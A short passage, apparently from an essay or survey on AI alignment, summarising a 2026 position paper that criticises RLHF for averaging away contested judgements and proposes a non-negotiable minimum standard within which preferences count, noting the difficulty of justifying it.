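Others want to limit what people's preferences can decide. *Position* (2026) criticises RLHF for averaging away contested judgements, and proposes that developers first set a non-negotiable minimum standard and consider preferences only within it. The paper acknowledges that this would exclude many preferences people really have. The standard would protect minorities from a hostile majority, but developers would need to justify it to people who reject it, and they couldn't do so by holding a vote, because the standard is meant to limit what votes can decide.
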